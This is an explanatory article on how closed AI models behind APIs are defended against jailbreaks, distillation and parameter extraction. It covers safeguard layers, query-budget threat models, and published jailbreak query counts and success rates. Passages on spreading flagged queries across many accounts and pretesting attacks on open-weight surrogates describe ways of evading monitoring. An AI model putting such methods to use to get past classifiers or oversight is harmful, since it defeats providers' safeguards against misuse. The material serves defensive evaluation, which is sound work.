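# Query Limits, Monitoring and Transferred Attacks: How Well Closed AI Models Are Protected Behind an API

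## What a closed model API offers and what attackers want from it

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the trained parameters secret and lets other people use the model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Anthropic sells its Claude models this way, and OpenAI its GPT models. The model stays on computers run by the developer or its cloud partners, so the API provider can count requests, charge for them, inspect them and refuse them. Each of these powers is a possible defence against people who want something from the model that the provider does not intend to give.

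### Weights, tokens and queries

Large AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's mistakes. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on general-purpose AI. The weights are the product of that spending, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own or rented machines, without an account or monitoring.

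Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, study it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A company that keeps its weights closed can add content filters and enforce rules of use because, as the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) points out, it controls every point of access. Some APIs offer an intermediate level of access, letting customers train a model further on their own examples without giving them the weights.

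Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for GPT-4. To produce the next token, the network converts the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers. A final matrix of weights turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities, so a probability of 0.5 becomes about −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 becomes about −4.6. Someone who receives log-probabilities along with the text can see how likely each chosen token was, which the text alone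 doesn't show.

One request and the answer to it make up a query; company reports often call it an exchange. More can travel in a query than a question and a reply. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, list what an API may accept:

- the prompt and the earlier turns of a conversation
- a system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the model
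- settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of tokens
- a prefill, which is a set of opening words that the model must continue from.

Providers differ on the last of these. DeepSeek supports prefill, while Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards.

Before returning an answer, the provider may filter it, cut it short or rewrite part of it. The customer always gets text and sometimes gets log-probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on extraction risk, treats access to log-probabilities as a scale, from none, to those of the few most likely tokens, to those of the whole vocabulary. Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, the text in which they work towards an answer. Providers tend to guard these traces. OpenAI, for example, returns only summaries of those from its o-series models.

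### The layers between user and model

Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard for its model Claude Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. OpenAI's safeguards are similar. Security engineers call this approach defence in depth. It makes an attacker get past several layers, because no single layer is enough on its own.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. This layer is in the model's weights, and a published score sometimes covers only this layer. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, come from the main model without its production safeguards, so they probably understate how hard the finished product is to break. According to the system card, OpenAI also linked this layer to its account system by training the model to refuse more readily when the company has flagged the user as potentially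 high risk.

A safeguard classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. A flag is the record of such a judgment. A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly flags. Providers can choose to accept a high rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for example, explains that the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then still reaches something harmless, but customers doing ordinary security work face more refusals. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Anthropic can also add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation to steer the answer.

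Account rules decide who may use a model and what happens after suspicious behaviour. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of its API documentation, describes these rules for models with strong hacking abilities. If suspicious activity passes set thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and requests then return an error. If a business gives each of its end users a separate identifier, OpenAI may block only the user concerned, after human review and warnings; otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. Customers can appeal, and security professionals can apply for reviewed access to the more capable models.

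Monitoring happens afterwards, when staff or software review past queries for patterns of misuse. Cross-query monitoring compares flags from the same account or across many accounts, since a single flag may mean little on its own.

All these outer layers belong to the service, and a provider can vary them for the same model. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released together in June 2026, share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

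### Three things an attacker may want

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. Even one that is of little use to an attacker can seriously disrupt a provider's business, as happened with Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put both models under export controls on 12 June, three days after the release. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak gave attackers very little, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A new classifier now blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless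 coding requests.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, this usually involves collecting prompts, having the teacher answer them and training the student on the pairs. The method is legitimate, and developers routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it takes place within a company or uses an open model whose licence permits it.

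Distillation becomes a problem when someone does it to another company's closed model against the terms of use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, three US security agencies made similar charges against six China-based companies over campaigns aimed at Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). One worry is commercial loss, and another is that the student model can pick up the teacher's skills, such as coding, but little or none of its safety training.

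Extraction recovers model parameters or training data that the developer never released. Carlini and colleagues obtained the entire final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and estimated that recovering the same matrix from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000 in queries. The matrix is only a small part of a model, far from a working copy. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make the attack harder. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites attacks that recovered gigabytes of verbatim training text from production systems, including ChatGPT.

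Attackers need very different things from an API depending on their aim. Someone searching for a jailbreak can fail many times and needs only one success. OpenAI scores one of its tests on that basis, so the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* allowed attempts. But many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock a single behaviour, whereas a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours. An attacker whose plan has several steps may need a universal jailbreak or several narrow ones.

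A single answer is almost useless for distillation. The student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the attacker can collect, and refusals and poor answers waste queries. Reasoning traces are the most valuable outputs because a student trained on them learns how to break down a problem as well as its solution. The amount of data needed varies enormously. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and over 13 million to MiniMax, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art teacher. Improving one skill in an already capable model presumably takes far fewer examples than copying a broad range of abilities.

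Parameter extraction needs precise numbers. The attack by Carlini and colleagues applied to APIs that returned log-probabilities or let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. A provider that withdraws those features removes much of what the attack relied on, and customers who only want text will hardly notice. Recovering training data requires only plain text, provided that it matches a protected passage exactly or closely enough.

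### Why defenders count queries

Any attacker who works directly on a closed model has to send it queries. In their accounting of a distillation attack, Libon and colleagues count only the queries and the supply of distinct prompts. They leave out sorting the answers and training the student because these happen on the attacker's own machines, where the provider has no control. The provider does have some control over queries, since each one arrives with an account, an IP address and a time, and each has a price. Most APIs charge by the token and also cap the number of queries in a given interval, so an attacker who packs more into each query needs fewer of them but pays more for each.

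A provider can see every query without knowing what it is for. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on defending APIs that return scores, assumes that a provider cannot reliably separate extraction from heavy legitimate use, because the two overlap in volume and content. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) suggests that detection is more feasible, because a signal that is weak in any one query may accumulate over many. Anthropic's experience partly supports the second view. A single request for expert data analysis looks innocent, but the company recognised the campaigns when variations on such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. However, 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Anthropic can also report only the campaigns it noticed,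 so the number it missed is unknown.

An attacker can also develop an attack on a surrogate model, which stands in for the target, the closed model under attack. The attacker fully controls the surrogate, usually an open-weight model, and can try things out on it as often as the hardware allows, then send only the finished attack to the API. If the attack also works on the target, researchers call this transfer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute for an image classifier on the answers from its API and used the substitute to craft misleading inputs that could carry over to the original.

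The provider cannot see an attacker's work on an open-weight surrogate, so it cannot charge for it, limit it or detect patterns in it. Capable surrogates are easy to get. The UK institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Surrogates mostly help attackers looking for jailbreaks. A distiller needs the target's own answers, and an attacker seeking the target's secret parameters cannot find them in an open-weight model, so both still have to pay to query the API.

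## Stating how much access the attacker has

A limit of 1,000 queries per account per day is little help in judging how well an API protects its model, because attackers differ in how many accounts they have and how many queries they need. A group with 500 accounts can send 500,000 queries a day, while someone who prepares an attack on an open-weight surrogate may need only a handful. Nobody can test a provider's claim that a model is "protected by rate limits" unless the provider also describes the attacker it has in mind.

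The number of queries an attacker is assumed to have can also change which attacks look dangerous. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published jailbreak methods, giving each the same number of queries to the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, a method in which a second language model guides the search succeeded on 60.5% of harmful requests within five queries per request, compared with 43.5% for a method that tries random variations. With 100 queries per request, random variation did better, succeeding on 96.0% compared with 91.5%. A provider that tested only five queries per request would learn little about what an attacker with many more could do.

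In the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, developers first write down what their safeguards must prevent, ideally with the threat actors and assumptions they have in mind. Most of the work is making those assumptions precise enough to test.

### Query budget, data budget and interface profile

Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by a triple, (Q, D, P). The query budget Q is the number of queries the attacker can make to the target, and the data budget D is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. The interface profile P describes what the API lets the attacker send, how the provider processes it and what the API returns. Libon and colleagues devised the triple for distillation, but it also works for jailbreaks with a few additions.

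Tests of distillation defences usually set Q equal to D without saying so. The tester takes a set of benchmark questions, sends each one once and trains a student on the answers. Suppose instead that an attacker has 10,000 prompts and some freedom in using them:

- With Q = 10,000, they can send every prompt once, or skip some and repeat others.
- With Q = 20,000, they can ask every prompt twice on average and replace bad answers. This matters a great deal if the defence works by making answers worse.
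- With Q = 4,000, they have to choose which prompts are worth a query. Libon and colleagues did not test this case, but they point out that careful selection could beat a random choice. Cutting Q by 60% may therefore cost the attacker less than 60% of the benefit.

The two budgets need separate numbers because different things limit them. Good prompts take work to write or collect, while prices, rate limits, quotas and bans restrict only the number of queries. In a jailbreak search, D rarely matters much because an attacker can reword the same harmful request as often as they like.

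P has three stages. The first is input, which includes features such as prefill. The second is the provider's processing, such as summarising reasoning traces. The third is output, which may include log-probabilities or the model's intermediate calls to software tools as well as text. A processing step matters here for its effect on the attacker, whatever the provider's reason for it. Summarising reasoning traces, for example, also reduces waiting times.

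No single number can sum up P, and changing one feature can matter more than doubling the budget. When Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that distorts answers to spoil their value as training data, allowing prefill removed most of the remaining protection. Providers also change their interfaces, so a profile should give the date it describes.

Libon and colleagues mainly limit the attacker's queries to the target and don't count work on the attacker's own machines. The main limit set by He and colleagues is also on queries to the target, but they report the attacker's calls to helper models separately. They found that none of the methods driven by a language model kept both counts low. Ignoring local work is the cautious choice for a defender, because it assumes an attacker who will do any amount of it to save a query. But it overstates what someone with a laptop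 and little money can do.

### What the attacker can observe

The output stage of P has a longer history than the rest of the framework. It goes back to research on image classifiers, where an attacker changes a picture slightly so that the model mislabels it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted these attacks by the information they use. The US standards agency NIST (2025) still uses much the same division:

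- In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. They can therefore calculate gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the output.
- In a score-based attack, they see the model's confidence in its possible answers and can use it to estimate the gradients.
- In a decision-based attack, they see only the final label.

Brendel and colleagues classed transfer attacks separately, since these start from a substitute model. They argued that decision-based attacks deserved more attention because deployed systems rarely reveal scores.

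In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how many queries an attacker needs to make a classifier give an image a particular wrong label, depending on how much of the classifier's output the attacker sees. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker saw the probabilities of all labels, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. Withholding the probabilities therefore multiplied the number of queries by more than 200, but at least 90% of attacks still succeeded in all three settings.

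That protection weakened as attack methods improved. According to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), the original decision-based attack needed over 100,000 queries. Later work cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and NIST now says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. These figures come from different tasks, and some attacks had the easier goal of producing any wrong label. Still, the number of queries needed has clearly fallen, so a count from an old paper is a poor basis for a rate limit.

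For language models, log-probabilities correspond to scores. An API that returns only text is closest to the decision-based case, though a page of text reveals far more than a label.

Anyone who borrows a query budget from this literature should also check how it is counted. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), it is the maximum number of queries per input. He and colleagues similarly set their limit per harmful request, so 100 queries for each of 200 requests could add up to 20,000. They count every generated answer as a query, even when one API request returns several. An assessor whose API can return several answers per request should do the same, or Q will be too low.

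### How large a budget to assume

Libon and colleagues suggest basing Q on the cost of the attacker's next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch, rather than on the size of a benchmark. If the alternative would cost $2 million and a query costs two cents, the attacker could buy up to 100 million queries before distillation became more expensive, leaving aside the cost of prompts and training. A test with 5,000 queries would provide almost no evidence about what this attacker could do.

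Someone who wants harmful help could instead use a weaker open-weight model or work without a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) compares the time a user would need to get past the safeguards with the time the answers would save. If the jailbreak takes more time than the answers would save, the user has little reason to attempt it.

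The other suggestion from Libon and colleagues is the matched-utility budget, which they base on legitimate customers. Some defences make every answer a little worse, so a customer who needs a correct answer sometimes has to ask again. If customers need *m* queries per prompt on average, the attacker should get the same allowance:

Q = D × m

If an attacker has 10,000 prompts and needs an average of *m* = 1.6 queries to get a correct answer to each, the total number of queries, Q, is 16,000. A stronger distortion raises *m* and therefore the number of queries the attacker needs. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark of distillation defences, a provider can't easily allow retries for customers and deny them to attackers, because both groups' queries look the same to an API.

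The matched-utility budget is best treated as a minimum, because a determined attacker will spend more than an ordinary customer. Libon and colleagues also estimated *m* only from prompts that the model solved within 16 attempts, which excludes the hardest ones. The method is also of little use for judging a defence that leaves the answers unchanged, such as an identity check.

Some margin is sensible whichever starting point an assessor chooses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the company's own testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than they do.

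### What a jailbreak search adds

A distillation query can look entirely ordinary, but a failed jailbreak attempt often looks like what it is. The number of flags an attacker can afford may therefore run out long before the number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues write the attacker's cost as

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

The base cost is mostly the price of a query. The extra cost comes from slower service, suspension or the loss of an account. For example, if a new account costs $20 and lasts for ten flags, each flag costs $2, which is 100 times the price of a two-cent query.

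"Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs" reports tests on an image classifier in which at least half the queries in every existing attack were of the kind a security system would flag. The paper's modified attacks drew fewer flags but sometimes needed far more unflagged queries. The stealthiest version of one attack cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 and multiplied unflagged ones by 350 to 1,400. That tradeoff makes sense only if a flag hurts the attacker about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query. Because the actual harm from each varies from one service to another, the paper recommends that researchers report both counts.

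*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, argues that even a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert defenders. This is convincing if they all come from one account, but an attacker who spreads them over 200 accounts sends only one or two from each. Honest customers trigger flags too. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate queries, a business that sends 1,000 a day will get about ten flags daily. A provider that suspended accounts at the second flag would lose that customer, so its false-positive rate partly determines how many flags an attacker can accumulate before being suspended.

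The statement should also cover the attacker's accounts and time. Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how long it takes to get around them, and propose testing account bans separately. The main testers keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned a tester, the developer adds a penalty to that tester's recorded time. A second group measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and the result determines the size of the penalty. Otherwise, the main testers would spend much of their time replacing accounts.

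The added time is then used to estimate risk. Suppose someone needs 100 answers and would ask for ten a day, which would take ten days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards for all 100 requests adds 30 days, their chance of success on day 40 is what it would otherwise have been on day ten. Some people will give up before then. The delay also gives the developer time to repair the safeguards, so a slow attacker's method may stop working partway through. Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with very uncertain inputs and warn that it's hard to apply where a few requests could do serious harm.

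The statement should also record whether the attacker has a surrogate. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four things: whether the attacker could query the target before the final attempt, what the API returned, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. They treated access to a ready-made model as a further factor, because an attacker with no data still benefits from the data used to train it. Some attacks used a surrogate to reduce queries to the target, and others needed no trial queries, so a small Q may be enough for an attacker who can prepare the attack elsewhere.

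### A ceiling on queries

For an attacker who does have to query the target, three numbers give a simple upper limit:

Q ≤ N × r × T

N is the number of accounts the attacker can use over the whole campaign, r is the number of queries the provider permits per account per day, and T is the number of days an account survives. Fifty accounts with 200 queries a day each, surviving for ten days, allow at most 100,000 queries. Each defence acts on a different part of the formula:

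- Identity and payment checks reduce N by making accounts harder to get.
- Rate limits and quotas reduce r.
- Safeguard classifiers and monitoring reduce T if the provider suspends accounts on the strength of their flags.
- Cross-query monitoring can reduce N and T together, since a provider that links several accounts can close them all at once.

A rate limit alone is therefore easy to offset. If the provider halves r, an attacker can restore their earlier level of access by doubling N.

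The attacker's budget sets a second limit on the number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of an image-screening API that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a million queries cost about $2,400. The lower of the two limits determines how many queries the attacker can make. Changes to P, such as withdrawing log-probabilities, reduce what the attacker gets from each query but don't affect either limit.

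Flags can make the limit much tighter. If the provider suspends an account after *k* flags, and a share *f* of the attacker's queries gets flagged, each account lasts for about *k/f* queries. A campaign with *N* accounts then gets about *N × k/f* queries in total, regardless of the rate limit. The rate limit matters again if suspensions are slow. If staff take three days to review a flagged account, the attacker can use it at the full daily rate until they finish.

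### A threat-model statement

The first two columns below are a template for stating the attacker's access. The third fills it in for the Fernhill API, an invented service whose provider wants to know how well it resists jailbreaks. The attacker in this example has the same resources as Clymer and colleagues' "novice", a person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

| Item | What to state | Fernhill API |
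|---|---|---|
| Attacker and aim | Skill, money and what counts as success | A novice with just under $30,000 who wants useful answers to 50 harmful cybersecurity requests |
| Next-best alternative | What the attacker would do without the target | Use a weaker open-weight model |
| Data budget D | Number of distinct prompts available | No practical limit, since rewording is cheap |
| P: input | What the user can send or set | Prompt, earlier turns, system prompt and temperature; no prefill |
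| P: processing | What the provider does to requests and answers | Classifiers screen both; the API summarises reasoning traces |
| P: output | What the user receives | Text only, one answer per query |
| Accounts N | Total over the whole campaign | 20 |
| Permitted rate r | Queries per account per day | 500 |
| Elapsed time | Length of the campaign | 60 days |
| Flags tolerated | Flags before suspension, and share of attack queries flagged | 10 per account; 20% in trials |
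| Price | Average cost of a query | 3 cents |
| Surrogate | Models the attacker can run freely | One open-weight model |
| Query budget Q | The lowest of the ceilings | About 1,000 |
| Margin | Budget to use in the test | 3,000 queries |
| Validity | Date, and changes that call for a new statement | Today, until the interface, classifiers or account rules change |

The rate limit alone would let this attacker make 600,000 queries in 60 days, and the budget would cover almost a million. Suspending accounts promptly reduces the total to about 1,000, because each account lasts for roughly 50 queries. That figure depends heavily on the 20% flag rate found in trials. An attacker who tests prompts on the surrogate first might have only 2% of queries flagged, which would raise the total to 10,000. A threefold margin doesn't cover that increase, so an assessor should ask Fernhill how it arrived at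 the 20%, and whether the people in its trials knew how the classifiers worked.

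## Estimating how many queries a jailbreak search needs

Fernhill's attacker could send about 1,000 queries to seek 50 harmful answers, or about 20 per answer. Published query counts for a successful jailbreak range from fewer than ten to more than 250,000, so 20 could be plenty or far too few. Much of that range comes from differences in the attack used, the definition of success, how long the search could run and the target's safeguards.

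### Adding up repeated tries

Suppose that every try has the same chance *p* of getting a harmful answer and that no try affects another. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 2% chance of succeeding within 20 tries and about a 63% chance within 1,000. An even chance takes roughly 700 tries, and a 95% chance takes roughly 3,000. A model that refuses 999 times out of 1,000 therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

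The formula also applies to block rates, such as the figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier, but only if the misses are random. If a random 1% of tries got through, an attacker making 100 tries would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. But the same block rate is also possible if the classifier misses the same few requests every time and catches all the others, and then repetition would gain the attacker almost nothing.

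Real searches depart from the formula mainly because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of an attacker's requests have a 0.2% chance per try and the other half have no chance at all. The average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries per request succeed on about 43% of requests instead of the 63% the formula predicts, and more tries can never raise that above 50%. When requests vary like this, putting the average chance into the formula overstates the attacker's success.

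Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for the variation. They try each request *n* times, estimate how the chances of success are spread across requests, and use that to predict the success rate after a larger number of tries, *N*:

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

When many requests have a very low chance of success, the exponent α is small and the success rate grows slowly with more tries. For example, if 100 tries broke 60% of requests and α is 0.4, then 1,000 tries should break about 84%. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 tries to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

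Tries on the same request aren't independent either. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that sending an unchanged request up to 500 times gained very little at temperature 0, where a model's answers barely vary. A prompt that had already worked once worked again about 20% of the time, far more often than an untested prompt usually does. The odds of success can also change during a search, rising if the attacker learns from refusals and falling if the provider suspends accounts or updates a classifier.

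### The counts from 2023 and 2024

Early automated attacks needed many queries, with one well-known method that used gradients taking about 256,000 per request. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, used far fewer with PAIR, in which a second language model proposes the prompts. They allowed at most 90 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4, averaging 23.7 queries per success, and on 73% of requests to Gemini Pro, averaging 23.5.

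Those averages leave out the searches that failed. Claude-1 was harder to break than GPT-4, even though its average was only 13.7 queries. PAIR succeeded on just 3% of requests on Claude-1 and on none on Claude-2. If every failed search used all 90 queries, the attacker needed about 120 queries for each success on GPT-4 and about 2,900 on Claude-1.

A year later, Hughes and colleagues used a cruder method, Best-of-N, which sends random variations of a request until one works. Sending each of 159 harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unchanged, succeeded 0.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 variations per request and 78% with 10,000. Against GPT-4o, the method succeeded on about half of the requests with 100 variations, a run that cost $9, and on 89% with 10,000.

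Success rose smoothly enough for Hughes and colleagues to fit a power law, a curve in which each tenfold increase in tries has a predictable effect. They used the first 1,000 text samples to predict success at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines how averaging over many different prompts can produce such a curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the fit, finding that jailbreak success doesn't follow a clean power law. Since both Hughes and Feng tested their predictions over a tenfold increase, an assessor has little basis for extrapolating much further.

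Newer models resist crude repetition much better, at least over short searches. He and colleagues tested several attacks on three closed models, allowing up to 20 queries for each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. ReCode, which they built after comparing the 11 older methods, was the strongest overall. The last column below is the average number of queries per request, including failures, divided by the success rate.

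| Target model | Best-of-N success | ReCode success | ReCode queries per request | ReCode queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 85% | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 80% | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 46% | 14.3 | 31 |

Repetition now works poorly at this query budget, but a well-designed search needs fewer queries than PAIR did in 2023. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant to ReCode, though a variant of the attack raised the success rate on it to 57%. All three models are older than Fable 5, so these query counts may not apply to the newest systems.

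### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Jailbreak success rates depend on the query limit, so rates measured at different limits can't show which attack is better or which model is safer. In the original papers, Best-of-N jailbroke GPT-4o on 89% of requests with a limit of 10,000 queries per request, while PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48% with a limit of 90. When He and colleagues ran both attacks on GPT-4o with a limit of 100, PAIR succeeded on 78.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 54.5%.

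Comparing attacks at one shared query budget isn't enough either. Feng and colleagues found that two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini had switched rank by the 15th try, another reversal like the one on Llama 3.1 8B. An assessor needs the whole curve of success against queries, or at least the success rate at the attacker's budget.

The estimate also depends on which queries are counted, and He and colleagues include refusals, blocked answers and any warm-up before the search. Counted this way and averaged over five models, the most efficient older method succeeded on 98.7% of requests within 100 queries and needed 3.9 queries on average. Eight fixed templates, which need no helper model, reached 90.7%.

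Some of those successes may be false. Software usually judges whether an answer is harmful, and a longer search gives it more chances to mistake a failure for a success. If a judge makes this mistake at random on 1% of failures, 100 failed tries will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. Chao and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 7% for Llama Guard, a widely used judge, and 16% for GPT-4. The real effect is probably smaller than the 63% calculation suggests, since a plain refusal is easy to recognise. To catch false successes, Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand.

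The comparison by He and colleagues also leaves out multi-turn attacks and the length of each query. It does not count the human work of writing templates either, so an attack with a low query count may still take a lot of preparation.

### Counting computation

Computer security experts have long measured a system's strength by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to jailbreaks by counting the floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used by the target model, any helper model and the judge. They point out that with a limit of ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% whether a model is jailbroken on the first try or the tenth, although the second case takes the attacker ten times the effort.

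Researchers ran three attacks on ten open-weight models, with at most ten steps per request. On the base version of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, all three attacks eventually succeeded on every request. But the gradient-based attack needed 6.4 times as much computation as the template-based one to succeed on half of the requests, because each of its steps tested 128 candidate prompts.

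Attacking the largest of three Qwen2.5 models instead of the smallest took 20 times as much computation with the gradient-based attack. With the template-based attack, it took only 2.8 times as much, and the attack still succeeded on 94% of requests. Within a single model, the computation needed to reach 50% success varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with cybercrime among those that needed less. This is another reason to distrust a single average across all harmful requests.

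Computation is the wrong unit for setting a query limit. He and colleagues object that outsiders can only guess how much computation a closed model uses, and that a combined total doesn't show how many times the attacker has to query the target. Computation is more useful for judging whether an attacker with little money could run the search. The evidence so far comes from models with no more than 8 billion parameters, so it can't be used to estimate the work factor for a leading closed model.

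### Searches against strong classifiers

The short searches above mostly tested how well a model refuses a broad mix of harmful requests. Searches need many more queries when a provider uses dedicated classifiers to block help with a narrow, dangerous subject. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the written rules, or constitution, that Anthropic uses to generate their training data.

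Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited outside testers to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (uncertainty range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

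The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no provider could accept in a commercial product. One apparent success in the test came from a software bug that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic later said that participants in a bug-bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against this first generation of classifiers.

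In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four systems with much lower refusal rates and reported the number of queries used. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Production queries refused |
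|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| The final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in even half the detail. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this protection, unlike the prototype's, is practical to deploy.

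The figure of 198,000 is much less precise than it looks because it depends on a single success. If successes occur at random, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 36,000 queries to several million. The improvement over the first system is also uncertain, because if the two were equally hard to break, the final system would still have one success or none about 15% of the time by chance.

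These totals also combine the efforts of many people of very different skill, who were looking for different weaknesses, so they do not describe one attacker's search. The one person who succeeded against the final system reported spending 30 hours on it. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in the third system, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. A determined specialist may therefore need far fewer queries than the table suggests.

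The classifiers cannot be credited with the whole difference between 198,000 and the 8.5 queries per success on GPT-5, because Cunningham and colleagues set a harder goal, used human testers and covered only a few subjects. A classifier trained to recognise questions about chemical weapons would not stop someone from getting help with fraud.

### One answer or a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it works reliably on the vast majority of questions in a subject, because someone without expertise needs dependable help with most steps of a plan. Getting a single harmful answer is much easier, even against strong classifiers.

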